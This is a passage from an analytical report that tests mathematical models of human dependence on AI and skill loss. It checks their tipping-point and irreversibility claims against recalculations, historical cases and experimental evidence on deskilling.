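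Supporting the claim that AI use can tip therefore requires measuring w. If w is above 1, the habit is more than twice as contagious when everyone uses AI as when the first users take it up. This is plausible where schools or employers redesign their work around AI, and less so where people use it alone and others hardly notice. At w = 1.5, the model is bistable, but only over a range of b so narrow that no observer could distinguish the tipping point from a steep rise.

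The formula for reinforcement matters as well as its strength. *Collective action through adaptive awareness* (2026) makes adoption depend on the share of adopters among a person's contacts, raised to a power d, and finds bistability when d is above 1. Consider a version without a network, x′ = 5x^d(1 − x) − x, where x is the share of the population using AI. If d = 1, any number of users is enough to start the spread. If d = 2, use dies out unless it starts above 28% of the population, and if d = 1.5, unless it starts above 4.4%. If d = 1.1, the required share is about one in ten million, so a single user would suffice in most countries. The absence of a threshold at d = 1 is a knife-edge result, because any larger value creates one, but when d is only slightly above 1 the threshold is too low to notice in practice.

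Who the first users are also matters. In Zhang and Cui's model, reinforcement depends on use in the whole population, while transmission occurs between contacts. If early use is concentrated in a well-connected tenth of the population, it starts more easily, but w has to exceed roughly 10 instead of 1 before its onset becomes abrupt. A habit confined to programmers or students has only a weak effect on everyone else. A model in which everyone meets everyone therefore probably overstates how easily local use turns into a sudden national shift.

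### Dependence that weakens human support

Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* publishes a complete set of equations for a model of AI companionship, so the same test can be run on it. The model divides a population into people who rely on human support, casual AI users and dependent users. It also tracks relational capital, meaning how available, trusted and satisfying human support is. Reliance on AI erodes relational capital, and when relational capital is low, more people turn to AI and fewer dependent users stop.

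Wang distinguishes two thresholds that are easy to confuse. One is the point at which a small amount of AI use begins to grow in a society with intact human support. The other concerns whether a stable state of high reliance already exists before that point. If it does, the society recovers from small disturbances but can get stuck in high reliance after a large shock, such as a period when people lose touch with each other.

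Wang derives an exact criterion for when the early trap can branch off from the human-centred state. If relational capital erodes and recovers at the same speed and casual users quickly become dependent, the criterion requires only that the extra recruitment caused by a complete loss of human support exceed the rate at which dependent users quit without that support. If relational capital affects neither recruitment nor quitting, the criterion always fails and reliance grows gradually from zero. It also fails when the feedback is weak. The trap thus depends on the strength of a feedback that researchers could measure, for instance by comparing how often isolated and well-connected people take up AI companions and give them up.

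As in the other two models, new users appear only where there are already some. The effect of adding a small rate of unprompted uptake again depends on the sign of the squared term, which Wang's criterion determines. If the criterion holds, the human-centred state disappears in a fold before the original threshold, but if it fails, the threshold becomes a smooth rise. A researcher who knew that some people take up AI companions unprompted, but not how strongly isolation drives their use, therefore couldn't say whether to expect a jump.

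## Whether the dependence is irreversible or slow to reverse

A society that has tipped into dependence might still recover. "Irreversible" can mean that the state is absorbing, so the model's rules allow no way out. It can also mean hysteresis, where people stay dependent after AI returns to its earlier quality or price, but a larger change or a strong enough push would free them. Or it can mean that people would recover, but too slowly for anyone alive to benefit. Better teaching can shorten a slow recovery, but only prevention helps if the state is absorbing.

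Park and colleagues make claims of all three kinds. Without the small constant ε in the learning term, H = 0 is absorbing. But forgetting removes a fixed share of the remaining capability at each step, so a population that starts with some skill never reaches zero. After 200 steps of complete delegation at the baseline values, it still has 0.25% of full capability. (Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.) This remainder is enough for skill to grow back with practice, so the claim of irreversibility depends on whether people start practising and how fast they relearn.

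Moon and Boudreaux's definition of the end state does not make it absorbing either. A single coalition that decides everything could still vote to share its power, so the end state is absorbing only if the coalition would never do so.

### How long relearning takes without AI

If AI disappears and people do everything themselves, D is 0 and the capability equation becomes

H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

In their supplement, Park and colleagues write that a population starting from zero would need about 2,000 time units to reach H = 0.5. Solving the equation gives the time to reach any level H:

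T = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε)).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, reaching 0.5 takes about 92 units.

The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), the time capability would take to rise from 0 to 1 if it always grew at its initial speed of 0.0005 per unit of time. But people learn faster as they regain skill. Growth is twice as fast at H = 0.01 as at zero, and ten times as fast at 0.1. The population needs 50 units of time to reach 0.1, another 42 to reach 0.5 and another 43 to reach 0.9.

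Park and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis also contradicts the 2,000 figure, giving recovery times of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25. The formula gives almost the same values if capability starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

Losing the skill is not much faster than regaining it. With β = 0.03, a fully skilled population that delegates everything takes about 154 time units to fall to 1% of its capability, and climbing from zero to 99% takes about 182. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe recovery as orders of magnitude slower than the loss, and write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. At the baseline values, regaining half of full capability takes at most about 55% as long as the delegation lasted, so a decade of delegation would require at most about five and a half years. The length of a time unit doesn't affect this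 result, because it scales both periods equally.

Park and colleagues fitted a learning rate of α = 0.013 and a forgetting rate of β = 0.004 to school tests. The size of the fitted decline implies that these are rates per year. At these rates, a decade of complete delegation would reduce capability by only 4%, and students who started at 0.64, the fitted average for 2003, would make up the loss in about eight years. A population at zero, however, would need about 350 years to reach 0.5. A decade's loss would take centuries to repair only if people learned far more slowly than they forget. School tests are the only case for which Park and colleagues estimated a learning rate, and there it was three times the forgetting rate.

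### Why people might not start to practise

All these recovery times assume that everyone gives up AI at once. If people remain free to use it, dependence is much harder to reverse in Park and colleagues' equations, because the dependent state is stable at every positive K.

Suppose that people take back a share q of their delegated tasks at each step, out of curiosity or because a tool fails. This subtracts qD from the delegation equation. With ε = 0, capability grows from near zero only if people do more than β/(α + β) of their tasks by hand, which is 37.5% at the baseline values. Most of the tasks they take back soon return to the AI, because it does them better and everyone else is using it. At K = 0.85 and q = 0.05, people do only about 6% of their tasks by hand. q has to exceed about 0.28 to destabilise the dependent state.

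At that rate, the endoscopists would have to take back more than a quarter of all delegated work every time step, or about every week and a half. Making the AI worse lowers the required rate only a little, to 0.21 at K = 0.5. Unprompted adoption of only 0.001 per step noticeably moved the upper threshold, so the model is far more sensitive to people who start using AI than to people who stop. When K is 0.85, a small amount of delegation near full autonomy shrinks at a rate of 0.075 per step, while a small return to practice near full dependence shrinks at 0.925.

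Park and colleagues also predict that removing AI would not restore capability once it had fallen below the saddle. This prediction depends on what removal means. If people cannot delegate at all, there is no saddle and skill recovers. The trap remains if the AI becomes useless but peer pressure keeps people delegating to it, which is the implausible K = 0 case discussed earlier.

Such a trap can arise even when people relearn quickly. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who either use AI or work alone, and who tend to copy peers with better results. Work done alone is worth as much as the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, and work done with AI is worth a fixed benefit b. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, someone who stops using AI regains half of full skill in three and a half weeks, but the population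 can stay dependent for years.

Experts switch to AI only if b exceeds 1. Once everyone depends on it, a person who stops has little skill to show and may give up before anyone wants to follow. Independent work spreads again only if each person who stops leads more than one other person to do the same before going back to AI. This happens when their average skill during the attempt exceeds b. At Lambiotte's default values, that requires b to be below 0.32. In simulations with 10,000 users, 20 unskilled people who stopped using AI could start a general return to independent work only when b was below about 0.32.

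Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49, but changing the speed of forgetting does not move it. Lambiotte infers that training people who return to independent work could make a return possible at a higher b. Tools that keep users mentally engaged would not change either threshold, but with them AI would have to keep its advantage for longer to lock people in.

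If people only copy each other, universal AI use is an absorbing state, because there are no non-users left to copy. Lambiotte removes this absorbing state by letting people occasionally choose at random. When they make 2% of their decisions this way, there are still two stable states for b between 0.48 and 0.82, but people can eventually leave either one.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, by Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar result with a closely related model, in which AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce similar output. When they replaced each person's skill with the population average, adoption jumped up at b = 0.925 and fell back only at b = 0.325. When they tracked individual skills, and skills changed about as quickly as habits, the gap between the two jumps narrowed to the range from b = 0.79 to b = 0.96. People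 who still worked alone had kept more of their skill than the average suggested, so independent work remained more attractive. A model that tracks only average skill, as the equations of Park and colleagues do, may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to go back.

A temporary increase in the benefit of using AI can leave people dependent long after it ends. Lambiotte raised the benefit, b, from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time, as a period of low prices might. A simulated population counted as still dependent if most people used AI 400 weeks after b had returned to 0.6. When 2% of decisions were random, no population stayed dependent after 15 weeks of the higher benefit, but every one did after 17. Lambiotte notes that any finite population would eventually escape by chance.

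### When skill does not return even without AI

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a learner who relies more on AI when it does better than the learner's own work. The model has two stable states. The trap depends on the learner being free to adjust delegation, because fixing it at any level leaves only one stable state. If delegation is fixed at zero, skill returns to its maximum from any positive starting point.

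A stronger form of irreversibility appears in Battu (2026), *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*. Adaptive capacity z is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and s is the share of activity that people spend exploring and testing ideas. In the notation of the paper,

z′ = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

Here η is the speed of rebuilding and ρ is the speed of decay. Battu assumes that γ is above 1, which makes rebuilding especially hard from a low level. Battu's reason is that people need mentors, established routines and some prior competence to turn experience into new ability.

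In Battu's example, γ is 2 and people spend 85% of their activity exploring when they have no AI. If a long period of AI use has pushed capacity z below about 0.046, it continues to fall after the AI is gone. From any higher level, it climbs back to about 0.95. Battu calls this structural hysteresis rather than slow adjustment because capacity below that threshold won't recover unless someone raises it above the threshold or makes rebuilding easier.

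If γ were exactly 1, as it is in Park and colleagues' learning term without ε, capacity in this example would recover from any positive level. A γ slightly above 1 creates a minimum level for recovery, but at γ = 1.1 that minimum is only about 10⁻¹⁴, and no real population could fall below it while anyone still had the skill. The case for a trap that outlasts AI therefore depends on how much harder it is to rebuild a weak capability than a strong one.

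| Model | If everyone stops using AI | If people may still use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Half of full capability returns in about 92 steps | Dependence persists at every positive K |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Skill returns to its maximum from any positive level | Dependence persists, even with fairly poor AI |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Skill returns at a fixed rate | Dependence ends if the benefit of AI falls far enough |
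| Lambiotte | Skill returns at a fixed rate | Dependence ends if the benefit of AI falls far enough |
| Battu | Capacity returns only from above a minimum | The model has no equation for how people choose |

### How much practice would break the trap

A rule that people must do a share p of their tasks by hand counters the trap directly by preventing them from delegating everything. In Park and colleagues' equations with ε = 0, zero capability is unstable if p exceeds β/(α + β). This threshold is 0.375 at the baseline values and about 0.24 at the rates fitted to school tests.

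Crossing this limit is not enough to restore autonomy. If people delegate everything the rule allows, capability settles at 1 − β(1 − p)/(αp). At the baseline values, this level is 0.1 for p = 0.4 and 0.4 for p = 0.5. To reach 0.8, people would have to do three quarters of their tasks by hand.

Park and colleagues' simulated practice rules look more hopeful, and scope may explain the difference. If AI can take on only 70% of tasks, people do the other 30% anyway, and a rule that reserves 20% of the AI-capable tasks for them raises their total to 44%. The formula then gives 0.24, 0.42 and 0.57 for rules of 20%, 30% and 40%, close to the simulated 0.305, 0.418 and 0.528. If this explanation is right, a rule of about 11% would prevent capability from vanishing at baseline, but the required share would rise as AI became able to do more kinds of work.

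### Teachers, schools and the cost of leaving alone

Park and colleagues recommend that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships keep ε above about 0.10, the level at which half of full capability would return in 45 units. However, their equations do not include teaching. An average capability of 0.01 could mean everybody has 1% of the skill, or one person in a hundred has all of it. Each simulated person learns only from their own capability, so 99 beginners relearn no faster with a master among them.

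In Lambiotte's simulations, the outcome depends on who has the skill, even without any teaching. Populations that started with the same share of AI users and the same average skill could end up fully dependent on AI or fully independent of it. In one set of runs, skill held by people who worked without AI affected the outcome about three times as much as skill held by AI users, whose ability was still eroding.

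Schooling also changes how far capability can fall. In some of their simulations, Park and colleagues replaced 2% of people at each step with newcomers of only average capability, so each generation started lower than the last. They report a slower decline towards dependence when newcomers instead had a fixed capability of 0.5. At the baseline forgetting rate, such newcomers would keep the average at 0.2 even if everyone delegated everything. If AI then disappeared, the average could rise to 0.5 in about 27 steps, provided schools still had enough skilled teachers to produce these newcomers.

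The recovery formula ignores the disadvantage of giving up AI while others keep using it. At K = 0.85, a person who starts again from zero would do worse work than the AI for about 126 steps, or more than three and a half years with the endoscopists' time step. Few people could accept this while their colleagues and competitors used AI, and hospitals could hardly let endoscopists practise on patients in the meantime. If an employer or profession made everyone practise without AI at the same time, nobody would be at a disadvantage to their colleagues, but the work would still suffer.

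The comparison with *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in aphids, is also limited because societies can relearn lost skills from one another through books, migrants and foreign teachers. *Buchnera* cannot recover lost genes in a similar way because it does not exchange genes with other bacteria. The comparison fits best if every society gives up the same skill at about the same time.

### Lapsed and lost skills

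The United States Navy's return to teaching celestial navigation is an example of recovery. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that in 2000 the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, and that the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. The Academy resumed lessons in the summer of 2015, on orders from the Navy's leadership. Accounts of the gap differ, however. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that the Academy had already cut its full class in the late 1990s, and Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* dates the return of training for ship navigators to 2011.

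Students had little skill left to build on. Michigan Public (2016) describes an instructor asking a class of 20 who had ever found their position by the stars. One student raised her hand halfheartedly and another hesitated. But the Navy had a textbook and, as Defense One (2015) reports, help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. In Park and colleagues' terms, H was close to zero among the students, but ε was not small.

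The Navy did not have to give up satellite navigation either. It wanted a backup in case of a cyberattack or equipment failure. The new course included only three hours on the stars, far below any of the practice floors calculated above, although nearly 600 students also practised on summer cruises. An organisation that needs a few competent people and a way to train more can preserve a skill with much less practice than a population that wants everyone to be good at it. The course shows that teaching can resume after a lapse of about a decade, but it does not show that officers became as skilled as their predecessors.

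It is hard to find a clear case of people handing a skill to a machine and then failing to recover it. Lasting losses of skill usually have other causes. On Easter Island, slave raids in 1862 and 1863 and the epidemics that followed killed or removed most of the people who understood rongorongo, the island's carved signs. About two dozen carved objects survive, but nobody has since been able to read them, because no other community knew the signs and no one had written down what they meant.

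## What data can show about tipping

A single history, such as the loss of rongorongo, rarely settles whether a society crossed a threshold, because nobody can rerun it under slightly different conditions. Researchers who can compare many cases look for four signs. First, the outcome changes abruptly at a certain value of the cause, and does so at the same value in new data. Second, cases near that value fall into two groups with few in between. Third, the outcome follows a different path when the cause shrinks than when it grows. Fourth, cases fail to recover once the cause is gone.

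Each sign of tipping can also appear without a tipping point. Two groups of outcomes can come from two kinds of people, and different paths up and down can come from a slow response. A case may fail to recover because something else changed in the meantime. A break is the easiest sign to see where there is none. If an outcome falls in a perfectly straight line as its cause increases, a single step in the middle accounts for 75% of the variation (own calculation). To count as evidence of a break, a step has to fit better than a smooth curve on data that nobody used to place the step.

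### White residents and the tipping neighbourhood

In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (2008), David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein used census data on American neighbourhoods from 1970 to 2000 to search each city for a minority share above which the white population grew much more slowly, or shrank, over the next decade. As a precaution, they located the break using one part of the neighbourhoods and tested it on the rest. Most cities had a break at a minority share between about 5% and 20%, and the share was higher in cities where white residents held more tolerant views. Rents and house prices showed little sign of a break.

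William Easterly tested a different prediction on census data from the same period in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009). In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, an all-white neighbourhood is stable and a mixed one is not, so white residents should leave mixed neighbourhoods fastest. Easterly found instead that neighbourhoods that began with a high share of white residents lost more of them than mixed ones did.

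Both findings can be true, because a city can have a real break in its migration and still have neighbourhoods that stay mixed for decades. Card and his co-authors showed that the flow of white residents changes abruptly at a certain point, which is the first of the four signs. Easterly's result counts against the second sign, since neighbourhoods that slide towards one of two end states should not stay mixed for long.

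Failure to recover is harder to study because somebody first has to remove the cause. Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024), in *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models*, describe how village councils in Kumaun and Garhwal, in northern India, limited woodcutting through strict rules and shared norms until the British colonial government imposed its own rules. After protests, the British restrictions were lifted, but the old restraint did not return, and the forests shrank rapidly. This fits a tipping point in which villagers follow the norm only as long as enough others do. Simpler explanations would also fit, such as that the councils had lost their authority and nobody rebuilt it, or that demand for timber had grown.

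Switzerland, by contrast, reversed its forest loss. Its forest cover reached a low in the first half of the 19th century, floods and food shortages alarmed the public, and new rules followed, including a federal forestry law in 1876. Forest cover then doubled. Farahbakhsh and colleagues read this as negative feedback, in which damage provokes a response that repairs it. A society that loses its skills to AI might respond in the same way, but the AI-dependence equations have no term for such a response.

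### Conventions in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers set the cause and repeat the trial, which a census does not. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), by Damon Centola and co-authors, reports one such experiment. Members of ten online groups met repeatedly in pairs and earned money if they gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters brought in a committed minority who always used another one. Minorities below about 25% of the group failed to change the convention, and larger ones usually succeeded.

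This is good evidence for a break, because the experimenters chose the size of the minority themselves. It is weaker evidence for the number 25. Shymanski and colleagues put most estimates between 20% and 30%, and the simple model of conversation described earlier, in which people repeat the opinion they have heard most often, shows how easily the figure moves (own calculations for a large population):

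| Number of recent opinions that people remember | Committed minority needed to overturn the convention |
|---|---|
| 1 | any |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 21 | 30% |

A tipping point of a quarter is therefore roughly right for people who go by their last dozen conversations. In the model, it would be higher for a convention that people have followed all their lives.

The way researchers estimate a threshold also matters. Shymanski and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the final share of adopters in their simulations and call the point where the curve reaches 50% the tipping threshold. The curve can reach 50% even if nothing tips. If ordinary people ignored the minority completely, the share of adopters would equal the minority's share, and the method would give a threshold of 50% (own calculation). The steepness of the fitted curve is more informative, as it was for K*.

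In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler used a threshold model to predict whether groups would abandon an old norm. Participants lost money if they behaved differently from others, while the experimenters gradually changed payoffs so that a growing number of people would have been better off under a new norm. The model's predictions were correct in 96% of cases. Harmful norms often survived even when participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high.

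Predicting a threshold from its causes is far more convincing than finding one in the data afterwards, since a researcher who searches long enough will find an apparent threshold by chance. Prediction was possible here because the experimenters set the payoffs. Nobody has comparable figures for how much a law firm or a school penalises people who refuse to use AI.

### Warnings before a collapse

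If a fold is ahead, a system should show it in advance. A stable equilibrium that is about to disappear pulls the state back ever more weakly, so disturbances take longer to fade. This is called critical slowing down. Random shocks then pile up on each other, which makes the state vary more and makes each reading more like the last. In the cubic x′ = r + x − x³, whose fold is at r = 0.385, the signs develop as follows (own calculations for small shocks):

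| r | Time for a disturbance to shrink by about two thirds | Variance compared with r = 0 | Correlation between readings one unit of time apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Most of the increase in recovery time comes late. Near the fold, recovery time only doubles when the remaining distance to the fold shrinks to a quarter, so an observer with noisy data may notice nothing until there is little time left to act. Abrams and colleagues list narrow detection windows among the practical limits of these signals. They add that tipping caused by noise or by a fast change in conditions produces no critical slowing down.

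Slowing down can also occur without a tipping point. The equation x′ = r − 0.1x − x³ has no bifurcation, yet its recovery time grows from 0.34 at r = −1 to 10 at r = 0 (own calculation), because the pull towards equilibrium is also weak when the response is steep but smooth.

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described a subtler source of false alarms in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). Researchers usually test warning signals on systems known to have collapsed, but some systems collapse by chance, with no fold approaching. Such a collapse requires an unusual run of shocks in the same direction, which makes readings vary more and makes each reading more like the one before it. Anyone who selects records because they end in collapse will therefore find the signals even where the theory behind them does not apply.

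The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake in court, where a prosecutor argues that the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent and concludes that innocence is unlikely. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 organisations are close to permanently losing a skill, and that a warning signal appears in 80% of these and in 10% of the others. A researcher who studied only the 20 would report that the signal works 80% of the time, but a regulator who monitored all 1,000 would get 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

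Park and colleagues suggest watching measures of skill for critical slowing down as AI approaches K*, but this is unlikely to work under their own equations. Near full autonomy, lost skill returns at the learning rate α, which does not depend on K, while a small surge of delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K). At the baseline values, delegation fades more slowly than skill returns only when K is above 0.90 (own calculation). At K = 0.85, a society that had settled into autonomy would still regain lost skill as quickly as at K = 0.5. How quickly people drop a new AI tool after trying it would be a more sensitive measure, because the time for delegation to fade grows from 4 steps at K = 0.5 to 13 at 0.85 and 40 at 0.95.

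### The complaint that everything tips

Some researchers think the vocabulary of tipping is used too widely. Manjana Milkoreit argued in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023) that scholars apply the term to many kinds of social change without showing how these differ from ordinary change. Robert Kopp and co-authors (2024) criticised talk of tipping points in climate research and policy more generally. They argued that the label covers too many different things to be very useful scientifically, and that it can distract from action that is urgent anyway.

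The literature gives them some support. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that models of people and their environment do not always have tipping points under realistic settings, but their review includes only models that clearly do. That is a reasonable way to study how tipping works, but treating the review as a sample of what such models usually show would be the same mistake as studying only systems that collapsed.

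Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, wrote their definition partly as a reply. They accept that thresholds quoted as single numbers, such as 40% deforestation for the Amazon, are too simple. They propose that anyone who claims a tipping point should answer four questions: what feedback drives it, what evidence there is for a threshold, how persistent the change is, and who would consider it good or bad. Several popular examples don't meet the definition. Gradual global warming lacks the required feedback, and Arctic sea ice has a feedback but may have neither a threshold nor persistence.

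The reply answers the complaint about loose language. It does less to help someone decide whether a particular claim is true, because a model cannot provide the evidence for its own threshold behaviour. Abrams and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a threshold's position strengthens the case for precaution. That holds if there is good reason to expect a threshold somewhere. If the evidence fits a smooth decline just as well, the case for acting has to rest on the size of the decline.

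### Evidence on deskilling

The feedback loop in the AI-dependence model requires both that delegation lowers skill and that lower skill leads to more delegation. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the first effect.

In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and co-authors had high-school students practise mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did much better during practice, but scored 17% lower than a control group on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm.

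Park and colleagues convert the 17% into a forgetting rate of 4.7% per session. But the 17% comes from comparing students with others who were learning the same material, not with their own earlier scores, so it measures reduced learning rather than forgetting. The experiment is good evidence that people learn little from work they hand over, which the model represents with the factor 1 − D, but it provides almost no evidence about β.

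Park and colleagues also see the results from the two versions of the tutor as preliminary support for two basins of attraction, because students who kept practising did well and those who delegated everything did not. But the students worked under different conditions, and a model with a single equilibrium for each tool would predict the same result.

A study of experienced doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors (2025) comes closer to measuring a loss. It covers colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* and *Augmentation or erosion?* both discuss it at length. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 endoscopists working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The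 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises critics' objections to the study. The patients in the before and after periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. The study also did not randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so seasons and other trends may also have played a part.

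Even if the whole drop was due to forgetting, it gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Park and colleagues derive 2% a week from a relative decline of 21% over 12 weeks. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 0.5% and 3.9% a week. The 2% rate is also an average over all three months, but exposure to AI in that period averaged only about six weeks, so a steady process would have to run at about 4% a week to produce the central estimate (own calculations).

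Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report what happened after AI was gone. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The measure was the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

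| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before. Six of the 13 individuals got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which looks like chance. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Budzyń's estimate of 0.69 lies outside this interval, though its own interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps it.

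Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in design could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after AI is removed. But the Norwegian study did not test the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so nobody knows whether they lost a skill and regained it or never lost it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, and may hardly have relied on it. Some inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

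The result is evidence against damage that persists in the short run after people stop using AI, but it doesn't help determine whether there is a threshold. In Park and colleagues' equations, skilled people also recover when they stop delegating, so the result is consistent with their model and with every model of smooth decline.

Brief experiments can randomise people properly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three trials. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

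| Trial | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The second trial is more reliable than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and AI helped weak participants pass this test. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group (own calculation from the reported numbers), so the groups no longer matched. The second trial tested skill before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

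Ten to fifteen minutes with an AI assistant can make people somewhat worse at the next few problems. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts until the next day. They suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and asking for help again more tempting. This would create a feedback loop like the one in the AI-dependence model, but through patience instead of skill. The trials did not test for this loop, since participants never got the AI back and had no chance to show whether they wanted it more.

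How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that in an experiment with logic puzzles, later skill depended more on how much people had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked for help. In both experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from differences between the people themselves. If the pattern holds, a single number D for the share of delegated tasks leaves out an important factor, which is how people use AI.

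As evidence for the second link, from low skill to more delegation, Park and colleagues cite data showing that less experienced programmers accept more of an AI assistant's suggestions. The model predicts this, but the reason may be that less experienced programmers do more routine work, which the assistant does well. The trial by Liu and colleagues offers slight evidence against the link. Participants who asked the AI for answers, asked it for hints or ignored it had scored about equally well on a test beforehand. However, that test had only three easy questions, so it could have missed real differences in skill.

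### What the school tests tested

Park and colleagues call their analysis of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, the primary empirical test of the model. They used 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, covering 2003 to 2022. The fitted model has three parameters: the learning rate, the forgetting rate and a factor that converts capability into PISA points. It accounts for 94.6% of the variation in the scores.

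The fit leaves out the part of the model that produces a threshold. Nobody measured students' delegation of mathematics, so Park and colleagues used the observed share of people with internet access as D instead of calculating D from the delegation equation. Capability therefore had no influence on delegation, and AI capability K did not appear in the fit. The capability equation alone has one stable equilibrium for each value of D. At the fitted rates, that equilibrium falls smoothly from full capability at D = 0 to nearly zero at D = 0.76 (own calculation).

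Internet access is also a strange measure of delegation. In Sweden it reached 97%, which in the equation means that Swedes did only 3% of their mathematics themselves. At the fitted rates, their skill would eventually fall to nearly zero, though it would take about 200 years to halve (own calculation).

The high percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the model must also have given each country its own starting value. If all 15 countries shared the same three parameters and nothing else, they would all have had the same score in 2003, when internet access had barely begun to have an effect, but their scores differed widely. Park and colleagues compare models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises every parameter and is better when lower. Their model has a BIC of 521, against 547 for exponential decay with 16 parameters and 541 for separate straight lines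 with 30. If the 15 starting values count as parameters, as the intercepts of the rival models do, the penalty rises by 69 and the BIC becomes 590, the worst of the three (own calculation). Starting values taken directly from the first test would not need fitting, but then the rival models should also use them.

There are only seven scores for the average of all OECD countries. On these, the model does better than a straight line, but its advantage over simple logistic decay is 1.7 on the Akaike information criterion, equivalent to odds of little more than two to one (own calculation). The average fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by 17 between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the scores hardly reflect chatbots.

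Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causes from such data, and they claim support only for the decay rates. Even that support depends on a generous reading. They treat the 38% of pilots who failed a test of awareness as a 38% loss of capability, and they convert a correlation among users of satellite navigation into a loss of about 30%. In each of their four domains, they fit one adjustable rate to one number, which any model of decline could do.

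### A study that would test the threshold

A fairly cheap experiment could measure the missing link, the effect of skill on delegation. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups, teach one group a new skill thoroughly and the other briefly, then give both the same AI assistant and record how much each group delegates over several weeks. The baseline equations predict that, with K = 0.7 and 10% of tasks delegated, people at a capability of 0.8 should hold their delegation steady, while those at 0.6 should increase it by about 9% per step (own calculation). If skill makes no difference to delegation, the feedback loop is broken and the model's threshold has no support, however much skill people lose by delegating.

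Testing for the threshold itself would take longer, and it would need whole classes or offices because peer pressure acts within groups. Researchers could vary the assistant's quality by making it fail on a fixed share of tasks, and let everyone choose whether to use it. At each quality level, some groups would start with high skill and little AI use, and others with less skill and more AI use. In the noise-free equations at K = 0.85, groups that start at a capability of 0.90 with 5% of tasks delegated keep their skill, while groups that start at 0.80 with 10% delegated lose it. In a model with one equilibrium, both kinds of group would end up with the same skill and AI use.

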